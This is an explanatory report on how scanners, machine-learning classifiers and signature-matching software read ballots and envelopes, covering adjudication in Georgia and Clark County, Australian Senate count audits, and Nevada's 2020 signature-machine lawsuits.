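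Under Georgia's rule, the 8 percent mark does not reach the panel because the scanner treats the oval as blank and flags nothing, even if a person would recognise a small tick as a vote. A smudge that fills 22 percent of an oval counts as a vote, and nobody looks at it unless the voter also marked another candidate. The Board's rule gives the voter's mark priority over the scanner's reading, but only when a review finds that the scanner misread the mark. The eight faint marks that scanners missed in Muscogee County were found because a second program reread the images.

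A wider zone between the thresholds reduces both kinds of error but gives people more ballots to read. VotingWorks' *Reliably Detectable Marks* explains that a county can raise the threshold for a definite vote if reviewers check the marginal marks that fall just short of it.

### Overvotes and ballots that scanners cannot read

An overvote occurs when a ballot has more marks in a contest than the voter may cast votes. The scanner may read each mark correctly and still be unable to tell which one the voter meant. At a polling place, it can return the ballot so that the voter can ask for a new one, although Mahmood and colleagues observe that many voters feed the same ballot in again. When a ballot comes by mail, the voter is not present, so officials have to work out the voter's choice from the paper.

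The Movement Advancement Project's *"Voter Intent" Laws to Standardize Ballot Interpretation* counted 48 states with a law or rule for interpreting voters' marks in June 2024. In Georgia, if a voter fills the oval beside a candidate and also writes in the same candidate's name, only the printed choice counts. If one of two marks is clearly stray, the panel ignores it and counts the other. The panel may review the scanned image on a screen, as long as the system records the decision on the image and the paper ballot is left unchanged.

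A ballot that a scanner cannot read at all, perhaps because it is torn, needs a replacement. Las Vegas Weekly's *How Mail Ballot Processing Works in Clark County* describes the county's 2024 procedure. Workers inspected each ballot before scanning, and teams from both parties copied the votes from unreadable ones onto new ballots. If a ballot passed inspection but the scanner could not read it, workers logged it and sent it back for copying.

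Copying ballots can introduce errors. In Gordon County, Georgia, staff remade one ballot in May 2026 on a ballot-marking device whose election files did not match the scanner's, and the system recorded the vote for the US House incorrectly. Ballots can also be held up during copying. The Nevada Independent reported in November 2024 that Clark County had found more than 1,600 uncounted ballots at the duplication stage, the day before counties were due to certify their results. Counting them changed no winners but reduced the lead in one North Las Vegas council race from nine votes to eight.

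### Clark County's review teams

Clark County, which contains Las Vegas, is the most populous county in Nevada. In 2022, its Dominion scanning system used fixed thresholds to flag 19,580 ballots for review. A two-person team with members from different parties looked at each ballot on a screen and decided what the voter had meant.

The county's Audit Department, which is separate from the election office, examined the process in a July 2023 audit. It checked a sample of the teams' decisions and found them correct. It also found a weakness, which it rated high risk, in the controls on who could change a ballot. A supervisor at a separate terminal could open any ballot in the adjudication software and change it without anyone else's approval. The software recorded each change in a log that staff could not edit, but the log identified only the terminal. Because the office kept no record of which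 team sat at which terminal, nobody could tell from the log who had made a decision.

The Clark County Audit Department's *The Election Department Fully Resolved Most Findings* (2026) followed up on these findings by examining the 2024 general election. The election office had introduced a handwritten log of every ballot that a supervisor changed. According to Audit Department slides, the log also names a second supervisory employee for each change, and senior managers compare it with the system's activity report. The auditors considered the high-risk finding resolved.

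They considered the problem with team records only partly resolved. The office had started a sign-in log for the review room, but it was complete for only 18 of 24 sessions in 2024. Each of the other six lacked one or two names. In November 2025 the office began requiring every team member to sign in and out with a full name, the time and the station number, and supervisors must now check and sign the log.

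The auditors list only procedural fixes for adjudication, and none of them removes the supervisor's access in the software. Managers who compare the handwritten log with the system's report can find a change that appears only in the report, but not one that a dishonest supervisor kept out of the log and faulty or altered software left out of the report. The paper ballot would still reveal that change, because adjudication changes only the electronic record.

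### Learned models for reading marks

There is no known documented case of an American election office using a learned model to adjudicate ballots in 2025 or 2026. The U.S. Election Assistance Commission's *AI in Action* (2026) describes election offices using AI to draft social media posts, schedule poll workers, forecast turnout, transcribe meetings and prepare training material. It advises offices not to start with legal determinations or critical processes, and deciding whether a mark is a vote is both. However, a learned model inside a scanner could have gone unnoticed, because manufacturers had not yet published how their scanners classify marks when Mahmood and colleagues wrote in 2025.

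Mahmood and colleagues, most of them at the University of Connecticut's Voting Technology Center, cite earlier work by Barretto and others in which learned models beat simpler methods and reached up to 99.9 percent accuracy on ballots that people had labelled. At that accuracy, a classifier misreads one oval in a thousand. If errors fall at random, a ballot with 50 ovals has about a 5 percent chance of at least one misreading.

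The Connecticut team did not test any manufacturer's software. They trained six common types of image classifier on two sets of pictures. One set contained 42,679 images of ovals, of which 35,429 were blank and 7,250 filled, with no doubtful marks. The other added 423,703 artificial marks that the researchers had designed to lie close to the line between a vote and a blank. The models ranged from a support vector machine, which here draws a single straight boundary between the two classes, to large neural networks. On ovals that were clearly blank or clearly filled, every model scored above 99.9 percent, except the support vector machine trained on the mixed set, which scored 91.7 percent. The mixed set was much harder:

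| Model | Adjustable numbers in the model | Accuracy on mixed images after training on clear marks only | Accuracy on mixed images after training on mixed images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | 2,001 | 78.9% | 59.5% |
| Small convolutional network | 28,818 | 77.8% | 91.7% |
| ResNet-20 | 568,033 | 78.6% | 90.9% |
| VGG-16 | 14.7 million | 78.6% | 93.0% |
| Twins | 56 million | 78.5% | 93.6% |
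| CaiT | 57 million | 78.6% | 92.0% |

These percentages are not error rates for an election, because artificial marks make up about nine tenths of the mixed set. *The Decisive Power of Indecision* (Fuller, Pai and Russell, 2024) uses an estimate that only 0.5 percent of real ballots have a marginal mark. The comparison still shows that a model can score almost perfectly on clear marks and do badly on the marks that need a decision. A test on ordinary ballots contains so few of these marks that the weakness would barely affect the average.

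The labels also limit what "accuracy" means here. They came from a conventional scanner, so a model scored well if it agreed with that scanner. The scanner may not have read the marks as a review panel would, and states differ on how panels should read them. Mahmood and colleagues recommend that states write their voter-intent rules precisely enough for researchers to build shared, labelled sets of marginal marks. They also suggest that scanners privately alert voters to doubtful marks, which would let voters clarify what they meant.

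Changes in printing can also reduce accuracy, and election offices use ordinary printers when they run out of ballots. When the researchers printed ovals on an office laser printer and scanned them again, accuracy fell from above 99 percent to below 90 percent. A second program that removes printing noise brought five of the six models back above 99 percent on a test of 500 blank ovals.

Some of the models also misread deliberately altered ballots often enough to change the result of a close contest.

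### What a hand audit protects

A county could replace its scanners' thresholds with any of these models and still check the winner with a risk-limiting audit, because auditors read the paper ballots rather than rely on the software's classifications. The audit may not explain why an outcome was wrong, however, and Mahmood and colleagues note that finding the cause can be complicated or impossible.

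Auditors need the paper that the voter marked. If they draw a duplicate and read that instead, they repeat any mistake the copying team made, so the original must remain available and officials must be able to match it to the copy.

Contests that officials do not audit have no such protection, and many of these are small and close. In Nevada in 2020, 12 of 52 state legislative races had margins below 5 percent, including two below 1 percent. Missed votes are also hard to spot in the totals. In those races, 11.7 percent of ballots had no vote, so a scanner that missed some faint marks would add only slightly to a large number of apparent blanks.

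A classifier that makes many small errors also adds to the labour of an audit, even if the reported winner is correct, because each discrepancy can lengthen the work. Marginal marks have the same effect even when the software works properly. Colorado's 2020 ballot comparison audit of the presidential contest produced hundreds of discrepancies, and ambiguous marks are one known source of them.

The identifying numbers that ballot comparison relies on also put privacy at risk. If they reveal the order people voted in, someone who watched the line could connect a voter with a ballot. The Georgia State Election Board (2026) voted 3–1 in July to begin writing a rule about such a flaw, known as DVSorder. Its draft, *Ballot Secrecy* (2026), would have required the secretary of state to update scanners and other equipment by 15 September so that they randomise the numbers properly.

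*MarkMatch* (2025) describes a learned model that searches for ballots marked by the same person, which could help auditors find ballot stuffing. If such a program works well, anyone could also use it to group published ballot images by the person who marked them, and a hand audit of the outcome would not prevent this.

### Recording doubt on the cast vote record

Some of the extra audit work arises because a cast vote record has to list an unclear mark as either a vote or a blank, even if two careful people would disagree about which it is. In the 2024 paper, Fuller and colleagues propose that the scanner record the uncertainty. In the simpler version, which they call conservative, the record lists every plausible reading of the mark. In the other, which they call Bayesian, it gives each reading a probability, for example 72 percent for one candidate, 2 percent for the other and 26 percent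 for no vote.

The saving comes from smaller discrepancies. Suppose auditors are equally likely to read a mark as a vote for the reported winner or as a blank, and an ordinary scanner is equally likely to record either. Half the time they agree. The record overstates the winner's lead by one vote a quarter of the time and understates it by one vote another quarter. These errors cancel out on average, but a run of overstatements can prolong an audit. If the record lists half a vote instead, it is always off by half a vote in one direction or the other. The variance, which here is the average squared error, falls from 1/2 to 1/4.

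The conservative version does not count doubtful marks as votes for the reported winner. If the auditors then read one as a vote for the winner, that reading can only strengthen the evidence. The drawback is that the audit tests a smaller lead.

Fuller and colleagues simulated audits of a two-candidate contest with 100,000 ballots, of which 0.5 percent had a marginal mark, and a small rate of ordinary errors. The risk limit was 5 percent. The table gives the sample size large enough for 95 percent of the simulated audits to finish, which matters to officials who want to avoid a second round.

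| Margin | Ordinary record | List of plausible readings | Probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 1,028 | 938 | 920 |
| 2 percent | 469 | 420 | 415 |
| 3 percent | 283 | 263 | 271 |

At a 1 percent margin, listing the possible readings of an unclear mark saves about 9 percent of the ballots, and recording probabilities saves 10.5 percent. The average sample falls less, from 608 ballots to 595 with the list and 583 with probabilities. The fifty-fifty marks in this simulation also favour the probability version. That version can do worse than an ordinary record if the scanner's probabilities do not match how auditors read the marks, and in some simulations it needed far more ballots. Fuller and colleagues consider the list easier to explain to the public and easier to introduce, since nobody has to estimate a probability.

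The larger reduction in work may be in adjudication. If people had to settle every marginal mark before an audit, a state with 2 million ballots would need to review about 10,000 of them, while the audit itself needs about 1,000 at a 1 percent margin. The new records would also help explain discrepancies. An observer could see that the scanner had flagged a mark as doubtful before the auditors disagreed about it, and could concentrate on the discrepancies without that explanation.

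Fuller and colleagues expect that modern scanners would need only a software update and that the auditors' task would stay the same. Clear Ballot, a manufacturer whose technology 13 states use, already publishes images of marks with estimated probabilities.

The new records could also help settle a dispute after an audit. A losing candidate would examine the ballots under supervision and file a rival set of records. If the two sets show different winners, they must differ on at least one ballot, and officials can fetch that ballot to see which set is wrong. They would repeat this a few times to allow for honest mistakes, and a smaller margin would not require them to check more ballots. However, a full set of records is expensive, so candidates with less money would find it harder to mount a challenge.

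Both the conservative audit and this procedure require that the same candidate win under every plausible reading of the doubtful marks. If 500 ballots could each count for either of two candidates, one of them must lead by more than 500 votes on the remaining ballots. Otherwise, the records do not establish a winner, and people have to read the doubtful ballots.

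## The Australian Senate: software that reads handwritten preferences

Voters for the Australian Senate, the upper house of the national Parliament, rank parties or candidates by writing numbers in boxes. Since 2016, software has read their handwriting. Voters cast more than 16 million ballots in 2025. Each of the six states and two territories holds its own contest. A state usually elects six senators at a time, or twelve when the whole Senate is up for election, and a territory elects two.

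### From handwriting to a data file

Victoria's Senate ballot paper in 2016 listed 116 candidates in 40 columns. Voters can rank whole parties in boxes above a line or individual candidates in boxes below it. A vote for a party counts as a ranking of its candidates in the order the party listed them.

The Australian Electoral Commission, which runs federal elections, describes the counting process in *Central Senate Scrutiny* (2024). Staff count first preferences by hand at the polling place and again at a local centre, then send the ballots in sealed containers to a central site. Workers there scan the ballots, and optical character recognition software turns the handwriting into numbers. An operator checks any ballot with marks that are unusual or that the software could not read. A second operator then types in all the preferences on every ballot without seeing the earlier result. If the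 two versions differ, commission staff decide how to read the ballot. Candidates can appoint observers, called scrutineers, who may watch these stages and challenge a reading.

The recognition software is a classifier that sorts each handwritten digit into one of ten classes. The commission's description does not cover how it does this, but programs that read handwritten digits usually learn from labelled examples. *Random errors are not necessarily politically neutral* (Blom, Conway and colleagues, 2020) reports that the best published program misread 0.18 percent of the digits in a standard test collection. Another misread 0.89 percent of all digits and mistook 0.72 percent of 4s for 9s. Ballots are harder to read than test collections because some voters write outside the boxes, but the second operator should catch most of the software's mistakes.

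One misread digit can remove several preferences. If the software reads a 3 as a 2, the ballot appears to have two 2s, and only the first preference counts. A misreading can also make the whole ballot informal (invalid). A vote above the line is valid if exactly one box contains a 1. A vote below the line needs every number from 1 to 6 exactly once.

Typing in every ballot a second time does not protect against a bad scan. *Auditing Australian Senate Ballots* (Chilingirian, Perumal and colleagues, 2016) points out that the software and the operators both work from the scanned image. If a faulty or malicious scanner altered an image or used one twice, both readings could agree and still be wrong. Software could also change the stored preferences after the check. Georgia's image audit had the same weakness as the second typing, because it relied on the scanner's images.

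### How the votes fill the seats

The Senate uses the single transferable vote. A candidate wins a seat by reaching a quota, which is the number of valid ballots divided by one more than the number of seats, rounded down, plus one. *Analysing Guarantees in Australian Senate Outcomes* (Blom, 2024) gives an example with 55 ballots and two seats, which makes the quota 19. Candidate A has 10 first preferences, and B, C and D have 15 each.

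Nobody has a quota, so A, who has the fewest votes, drops out. All ten of A's ballots name C next. C now has 25 votes and wins a seat with a surplus of 6. Each of C's ballots then transfers at a value of 6 ÷ 25, or 0.24. Ten of them name B next, which adds 2.4 votes, rounded down to 2. B now has 17 votes and D has 15, so D drops out and B takes the second seat.

A real contest can take hundreds of rounds, which software carries out under fixed rules. Nobody has to trust that software, because the commission publishes the recorded preferences on every valid ballot and anyone can repeat the count. *Assessing the accuracy of the Australian Senate count* (Blom, Stark and colleagues, 2022) lists several open-source programs for doing so. Repeating the count does not check whether the published file matches the paper ballots.

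### Why nobody knows the margin

A risk-limiting audit usually starts from the margin. In a Senate contest, the margin is the smallest number of changed ballots that would elect someone else. Computing it is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. Some contests have more than 150 candidates, and Chilingirian and colleagues consider an exact answer infeasible in practice.

The gap in the last round can overstate how many ballots would have to change to alter the result. Ricky Muir of the Australian Motoring Enthusiast Party won Victoria's last seat in 2013, finishing 51,758 votes ahead of the sitting Liberal senator, Helen Kroger. Chilingirian and colleagues found that changes to 2,595 ballots would have given Kroger the seat. The changes move a minor candidate, Joe Zammit, ahead of Kroger on 1,294 ballots and ahead of a Greens candidate on 1,301. Zammit then survives count 224,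 so Muir doesn't receive the preferences he would have gained from Zammit's elimination and is eliminated next. About half of these changes appear to hurt Kroger, and none affects a first preference, the only kind that staff count by hand.

This also makes it hard to judge the effect of a single error. In a two-candidate contest, auditors know that a misread ballot changes the lead by at most two votes, but in a Senate contest, even a preference that played no part in the official count could matter if an earlier error changed the order of elimination.

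A risk-limiting audit also needs a full hand count to fall back on, which is prohibitively expensive when a state has millions of ranked ballots. Close results do occur, as in Western Australia in 2013, when an elimination decided by 14 votes determined who won the last two seats, according to a document in the Australian Electoral Commission's *FOI Request LEX3029, Schedule of Released Documents*. One lost box of ballots was enough to change the outcome.

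Researchers have since made progress on smaller contests. *A First Approach to Risk-Limiting Audits for Single Transferable Vote Elections* (2021) covers two-seat contests, including some in the territories. *3+ Seat Risk-Limiting Audits for Single Transferable Vote Elections* (Blom, Ek and colleagues, 2025) tests a method on more than 500 Scottish council elections with three or four seats. The method could often verify most of the winners, but the chance of verifying all of them fell sharply with more seats.

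Blom's 2024 paper takes a different approach for the large states. It shows that accurate hand counts of each candidate's first preferences, split into votes above and below the line, are often enough to establish who won the first few seats. Auditors could then concentrate on the later seats, which are usually the ones in dispute.

### Four proposals from 2016

Chilingirian and colleagues proposed four audits that avoid computing the exact margin, but none is a full risk-limiting audit. Tasmania's 2016 contest is the hardest test for these audits. Nick McKim of the Greens beat Kate McCulloch of One Nation to the last seat by 141 votes out of 339,159 ballots, so errors on 71 ballots could have reversed the result.

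In a Bayesian audit, auditors draw ballots at random and read them by hand. A computer uses the sample to simulate many complete elections. In one method, it puts the sampled ballots in a virtual urn, draws one, returns it with an extra copy, and repeats until the urn holds as many ballots as were cast in the real election. It then counts them under the Senate rules. If, say, 95 percent of the simulated elections produce the reported winners, the auditors stop. Otherwise they draw more ballots.

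*Bayesian Tabulation Audits Explained and Extended* (Rivest, 2018) explains that the audit works with any counting rule because the computer only has to run the count. The audit gives the probability that the reported winners are right, based on the sample and a prior, which is the assumption auditors make before seeing any ballots. This probability is not a limit on the chance of approving a wrong outcome. Chilingirian and colleagues estimated that 4,600 ballots would be enough in New South Wales and 23,000 in Queensland, but that Tasmania would need about 250,000, close to a full count.

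A program searches for small sets of ballot changes that would elect someone else. The size of any set it finds is an upper bound on the margin, because a smaller set may exist. If a sample shows that errors are more common than those changes, officials should re-examine all the ballots. For Tasmania, three ballots with errors in a sample of 2,500 would be enough, because the true error rate would then very probably exceed 71 in 339,159. This "negative" audit can cast doubt on a result but cannot confirm one.

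With a fixed-size sample, auditors check a set number of ballots, so officials know the cost in advance. If a sample of 1,000 ballots contains no errors, auditors can be 99 percent confident that fewer than 46 in every 10,000 ballots have one. That limit is useful in most states, but in Tasmania about 2 errors in 10,000 ballots could have changed the result. At that rate, a sample of 1,000 would contain no errors 81 percent of the time.

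In a conditional audit, auditors assume that every earlier elimination was right and test only whether the last two candidates should change places. Errors then have a known effect on the gap between them, so auditors can set a risk limit. Tasmania would have needed about 16,000 ballots for a 5 percent limit, if the auditors found no errors. The limit does not cover other ways the result could be wrong, but it could help a court rule on one candidate's challenge.

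### The 2021 Act

There was little public evidence about errors at the time. In 2016, commission inspectors checked 1,510 ballots and found four processing errors, but they looked only at the first six preferences. In 2019, Blom et al. asked 15 colleagues in Victoria to write down their votes and look for them in the published file. Twelve found an exact match. The other three each found a ballot that differed in one preference, which could have been their own mistake.

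In December 2021, Parliament passed the *Electoral Legislation Amendment (Assurance of Senate Counting) Act 2021*. It requires the commission to check "statistically significant samples" of paper ballots against the electronic data during the count. At a normal election, the commission must check at least 5,000 ballots nationwide. It must publish its method before polling day and the results within 14 days after the return of the writ, the document that formally names the winners. The Act also requires independent assessments of the security of the computer systems and, from 2023, of the software that distributes preferences.

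The sampling follows advice from the Australian Bureau of Statistics, included in the commission's *FOI Request LEX2979, Schedule of Released Documents*. The bureau assumed that 0.45 percent of ballots had errors, the estimate from 2019, and wanted 99 percent confidence that a sample from each state would show an error rate below 1 percent. This requires at least 828 ballots in each state or territory, and the bureau recommended more. The calculation does not use the margin of the contest.

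EY's *Senate Ballot Paper Assurance* (2025) describes how the accounting firm carried out the 2025 check. EY staff chose containers of recently scanned ballots, then three random batches of 50 from each container and five ballots from each batch. They compared each paper ballot first with its scanned image and then with the recorded preferences. The first comparison can catch a bad scan, which the operators cannot do.

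Choosing several ballots from the same container saves work but makes the results less certain if errors cluster, as they sometimes do. In 2022, for example, three of the ballots without a scanned image came from a single batch in Victoria. EY's confidence intervals match the usual formula for ballots drawn independently, so they are probably a little too narrow.

The 2022 figures below come from a draft of Axiom Associates' *External statistical assurance of the Senate ballot papers* (2022). The cryptographer Vanessa Teague obtained the draft through a freedom-of-information request titled *Axiom Associates report on the Senate scanning and digitisation process*. The 2025 figures also appear in the Australian Electoral Commission's *Senate ballot paper sampling outcomes statement*.

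| | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Ballots checked | 10,103 | 11,408 |
| Errors in scanning | 7 | 7 |
| Errors in recorded preferences | 33 | 37 |
| **National error rate** | **0.45%** | **0.44%** |
| New South Wales | 0.47% | 0.62% |
| Victoria | 0.64% | 0.51% |
| Queensland | 0.22% | 0.07% |
| Western Australia | 0.30% | 0.52% |
| South Australia | 0.47% | 0.44% |
| Tasmania | 0.51% | 0.48% |
| Australian Capital Territory | 0.26% | 0.08% |
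| Northern Territory | 0.17% | 0.25% |

The state figures for the two years are not quite comparable, because Axiom spread the seven scanning errors across the country in proportion to the number of ballots. The two contractors also confirmed errors in different ways. In 2022, a possible error in the recorded preferences counted only if three experienced commission officers, working separately, all read the ballot differently from the record. In 2025, EY decided after receiving the commission's advice. The 2022 rule may have excluded some real errors on which the officers disagreed.

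Thirteen of the 44 errors in 2025 had no effect on the count. Four of these involved ballots that were too damaged to scan but whose preferences staff had recorded correctly. The most common error in recorded preferences, with 16 cases, was cutting off a voter's preferences too early. *Exceptions identified in stage 2 s273AC Senate ballot paper assurance*, the commission's list of these errors, includes a 3 recorded as a 2, a 14 recorded as a 4, and a line across many boxes recorded as a 1. Other cases are disputes about handwriting, such as a mark that the commission thought looked like a 10 and EY read as an 11.

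### A close seat in New South Wales

EY found 11 errors among 1,781 ballots in New South Wales in 2025. Applying that rate to all 5,219,341 ballots in the state gives an estimate of about 32,200 ballots with an error. The 95 percent confidence interval is about 18,200 to 57,500.

Stacey of One Nation won the last seat, finishing 17,326 votes ahead of Labor's Beljic, according to The Tally Room, an Australian elections blog. If 8,664 full-value votes had moved from Stacey to Beljic, Beljic would have won. The estimated number of ballots with an error is more than three times that number.

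However, most of the errors could not move a vote from one candidate to the other. EY classified two of the 11 as having no effect. Six removed preferences or a whole vote, and three counted preferences or a vote that should not have counted. Those nine errors represent about 26,400 ballots. If each of those ballots changed the gap by at most one vote and the earlier eliminations stayed the same, about two-thirds of them would have had to favour Stacey to produce the whole lead, even if the rest made no difference.

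The commission asked the Bureau of Statistics how likely it was that errors had changed the result. In *Senate Election 2025* (2025), the bureau assumed that each error was equally likely to help either of the last two candidates, who together held 1,252,638 votes at the end. It used an error rate of 1.1 percent, the top of the confidence interval. The standard deviation of the net effect is the square root of 4 × 1,252,638 × 0.011, or about 235 votes. The actual gap is about 73 times as large, so the chance of a different result is practically zero. The bureau reached the same conclusion for Victoria and Western Australia.

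### Whether random errors cancel out

The bureau's calculation relies on errors having no systematic effect. EY and the commission reported no sign of bias, but 11 errors in a state are too few to rule out moderate bias. Blom and colleagues' 2020 paper shows how bias can arise even if the software misreads every digit at the same rate.

Researchers took the published ballots from the 16 Senate contests of 2016 and 2019, added random errors to the digits and repeated each count 1,000 times. With error rates up to 1 percent per digit, the winners changed only in Tasmania in 2016. There, McKim always won a seat without added errors, but at 1 percent McCulloch consistently won it instead.

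Random errors invalidated more of McKim's support than McCulloch's because of the rule for valid ballots. If software misreads one digit in 200, about 3 percent of ballots below the line will have a mistake in the six numbers they need, while a misread 1 affects only about 0.5 percent of ballots above the line. Of the voters who preferred McKim to McCulloch, 30 percent had voted below the line, compared with 19 percent of those who preferred McCulloch. When the researchers applied the same validity rule to votes above and below the line, the result mostly stayed the same.

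The error rates in the simulation were probably higher than the real ones. If 0.44 percent of ballots have an error and most contain at least six digits, the rate per digit is likely below 0.1 percent. The effect is therefore a concern mainly in very close contests, but those are also where an audit matters most.

The bureau also considered only the last two candidates. The 2022 guide by Blom and colleagues instead compares the number of ballots with errors to the smallest change a search program can find that would alter the outcome. The Poll Bludger's *Senate results finalised* (2022) reports that Ralph Babet of the United Australia Party took Victoria's last seat from the sitting Liberal, Greg Mirabella. The smallest change the program found, affecting 9,341 votes, would have given Babet's seat to a One Nation candidate. Axiom's confidence interval for the number of Victorian ballots with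 errors ran from 8,833 to 41,947. Because this range includes 9,341, the result would be inconclusive under the guide, which recommends checking more ballots. In New South Wales in 2025, the whole interval lies above 8,664, so the guide calls for investigating what the errors were and what caused them.

### What the samples could miss

Axiom's testers took a sample of paper ballots and looked for the electronic record matching each one. The draft report acknowledges that this method could not detect an electronic record with no ballot behind it, or two records for one ballot. The hand counts of first preferences limit how many records software could add unnoticed. If software replaced real records with false ones, some paper ballots would have no match, which the sample might reveal.

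Another objection is that, in both years, testers read the recorded preferences on a screen from the commission's own reconciliation system. Malicious software could show them the correct preferences and send different ones to the count. The 2022 guide therefore advises against reusing any of the original software in the audit. Teague, one of its co-authors, argued before the Act passed that scrutineers should receive the electronic data first and then watch officials retrieve the ballots. The guide also recommends choosing the ballots with a public random draw, such as dice rolls, after officials have committed to the data.

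The commission relies on several safeguards. Each ballot is read twice, separately, and goes to commission staff if the readings disagree. A digital signature protects each record, and scrutineers may watch the scanning and the sampling. The commission's *Notices* page reports that accredited assessors examined the security of the computer systems before the 2025 election and that the commission accepted their recommendations.

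The Act also gives scrutineers a way to check what the screen showed. Within seven days after the return of the writ, the commission must publish the preferences on every valid ballot, along with its batch and ballot number. A scrutineer who copied down the sampled ballots could compare those notes with the published file, which anyone can use to repeat the count. By then, the commission has already declared the winners. The Act treats the sampling as separate from the official count and sets no error rate at which the commission must check more ballots.

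## Clark County, Nevada: the signature machine and its daily audit

Auditors in Australia could settle most doubts about a recorded preference by looking at the paper ballot. In Clark County, Nevada, software also evaluates handwriting, but to decide whether the voter signed the envelope, and nothing in the election office can settle that for certain. In November 2020, the county's machine accepted roughly 136,000 mail ballot envelopes that no employee checked. Several lawsuits challenged the machine and failed. Nevada's legislature then required counties to re-examine a sample of such decisions every day. Under the regulation that followed, a county must stop using the machine if it finds one bad signature in the sample.

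### From the envelope to the decision

*Law v. Whitmer* (2020), in which Republican candidates for presidential elector contested Nevada's result, produced a detailed public description of the signature machine. The court relied on sworn testimony from Joseph Gloria, Clark County's registrar of voters, and Jeff Ellington, president of Runbeck Election Services, which makes the machine. The county acquired it for the June 2020 primary, when the pandemic sharply increased voting by mail.

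The machine, the Agilis, is a mail sorter similar to those the Postal Service uses. It photographs each envelope, detects whether it is signed, weighs it to check that it holds only one ballot, and reads a barcode to check that the ballot belongs to the current election. Runbeck sells the sorter with Parascript's signature software, a machine-learning model. The software runs black-and-white scans through seven algorithms, according to Reuters.

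The software scores how well the signature matches one on file, on a scale of 1 to 100. Clark County's threshold was 40 in both 2020 elections. If the score is 40 or higher, the sorter sends the envelope on for counting and nobody reviews the signature. If the score is lower, an employee reviews it, so the software cannot reject a signature on its own.

The threshold is only a cut-off score and does not show how often the software is wrong. A score of 40 does not mean a 40 percent chance that the voter signed, and a threshold of 40 does not make the machine accept 40 percent of envelopes. To measure the error rate at a given setting, a county would have to test the software on signatures by known authors.

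When the software sets an envelope aside, an employee compares the two signatures on a screen. If that employee is unsure, staff look at every signature in the voter's file, and in 2020 Gloria decided the cases that remained in doubt. Nevada law allows the office to reject a signature only if at least two employees agree that it differs from those on file in "multiple, significant and obvious respects". The voter can then cure the ballot.

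The court's findings give the percentages for November 2020, from which the approximate numbers below follow.

| | Envelopes | Share of mail ballots received |
|---|---|---|
| Received | about 454,600 | 100% |
| Accepted by the software | about 136,000 | about 30% |
| Sent to staff | about 318,000 | about 70% |
| First rejected for a signature mismatch | 6,864 | 1.51% |
| Cured by the voter | 5,506 | 1.21% |
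| Not counted because of a mismatch | 1,358 | 0.30% |

Staff accepted the signatures on about 98 percent of the envelopes that the software had set aside, so a low score was poor evidence that anything was wrong. Ellington blamed the reference signatures, many of which were low-quality images from the Department of Motor Vehicles. Below 200 dots per inch, the software reads an image as squares and cannot make a match. He testified that poor images make the software reject good signatures but not accept bad ones. That is plausible for images the software cannot read at all, but it leaves open how the software treats a blurred image just above the cut-off.

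The software's share of the work has since fallen. Hill (2024) reported in *How many mail ballots make it through the signature verification machine?* that the software typically accepted 20 to 25 percent of signatures. By then the county had two machines, each able to process about 18,000 signatures an hour. A county spokeswoman said more voters pass the machine's check when they submit forms to update their signatures.

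Ellington also testified that Parascript's software verifies more than 80 percent of American bank cheques. Banks learn of forged cheques when customers see them on their statements and complain. Election offices can't rely on voters in the same way, because a voter whose ballot someone else has returned may never find out.

### Clark and Washoe in 2020

The court gave weight to a comparison with Washoe County, which contains Reno and had no Agilis machine. Washoe initially rejected 1.53 percent of its mail ballots for mismatched signatures, almost the same share as Clark. Michael Herron, an expert witness for the Democratic electors, found no irregularities in Nevada. He had made a similar comparison of counties in a 2018 North Carolina congressional race, where the data were consistent with allegations of fraud.

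The comparison is fair evidence that Clark's software did not accept signatures at random. If it had accepted 30 percent of envelopes at random, and Clark's staff had been as strict with the rest as Washoe's staff were with theirs, Clark would have rejected about 70 percent of Washoe's 1.53 percent, or 1.07 percent. Clark actually rejected 1.51 percent, which fits software that mostly accepted signatures people would have accepted anyway.

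It also fits other explanations. Clark's staff may have been stricter than Washoe's, or its reference signatures worse, while the software accepted some signatures that deserved a second look. The two counties had different voters, files and employees, and one pair of percentages cannot separate these effects. Rates can also change for reasons unrelated to software. The court put the 2016 mismatch rate at 0.13 percent, both in Clark County and statewide.

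The comparison is weakest on forgery, which is rare. If Clark's staff had stopped 100 more envelopes, the county's rate would have been 1.53 percent, the same as Washoe's. So 100 forged signatures that the software had accepted would not show up in these figures. Herron also counted known cases of illegal voting in Nevada from 2012 to 2020 and found a rate of at most 0.00054 percent, or about 28 of 5.1 million ballots, but that count leaves out any forgery that nobody noticed.

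### Any setting from 15 to 85

The Agilis ships with a threshold of 50, and the contestants argued that Clark's setting of 40 was too low. Ellington replied that Runbeck recommends no setting and advises customers to run their own tests, which Clark did. He described the software's algorithm as logarithmic and said the acceptance rate therefore changes sharply only near the ends of the scale, and any setting between 15 and 85 would give substantially similar results.

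If that is right, nearly all scores must fall below 15 or above 85. That is possible, especially if a large share of the reference images are unreadable and fail at every setting. The scores would show whether this happened. The court's findings mention the county's tests before each election but give no figures from them, so the only support for the claim is the statement of the company that sells the machine.

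Even if the claim is true, it concerns how many signatures the software accepts. The signatures whose result changes when the threshold moves are the doubtful ones. If moving the threshold from 50 to 40 had added only half a percentage point to the acceptance rate in Clark County in 2020, the software would have accepted about 2,300 more envelopes. That is a small difference in workload, but more than ten times the margin in one state senate race that year.

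A better test would run the same scans at several threshold settings and have trained reviewers examine every signature whose result changed. It would also need signatures written by people other than the voter, because ordinary envelopes contain too few forgeries to show how the threshold affects their detection.

### The lawsuits

The first challenge, *Kraus v. Cegavske*, came before Election Day. The Trump campaign and the Nevada Republican Party argued that an emergency election law from that summer required an employee to check each signature. Judge James Wilson ruled on 29 October that the law allowed electronic checks. He noted that Cook County, Salt Lake City and Houston used the same machine, and found no evidence that Clark's setting had validated a fraudulent ballot or invalidated a genuine one. On 3 November, the Nevada Supreme Court declined to stop the machine. The challengers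 then settled in exchange for a better view of the room where workers copied damaged ballots, and Clark kept using the machine.

Las Vegas voter Jill Stokke and other plaintiffs sued in federal court on 5 November. Stokke said she had never received her ballot, although the county told her the signature on it matched. Zunino (2020) defended the machine for the state in *Declaration of Gregory L. Zunino*, writing that it "only authenticates the most precise signature matches using artificial intelligence" and pointing to its 30 percent acceptance rate. But Ellington testified that the low rate was largely due to bad reference images, so it doesn't show that the machine was good at choosing which signatures to accept. The judge denied an emergency order on 6 November, finding little to no evidence that the machine was verifying signatures incorrectly, and the plaintiffs later dropped the case.

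The court dismissed the third challenge, *Law v. Whitmer*, on 4 December, and the Nevada Supreme Court affirmed the dismissal four days later. The presidential margin supports the result. Joe Biden won the state by 33,596 votes, and the software alone could account for that lead only if about a quarter of the envelopes it accepted contained illegal votes for him.
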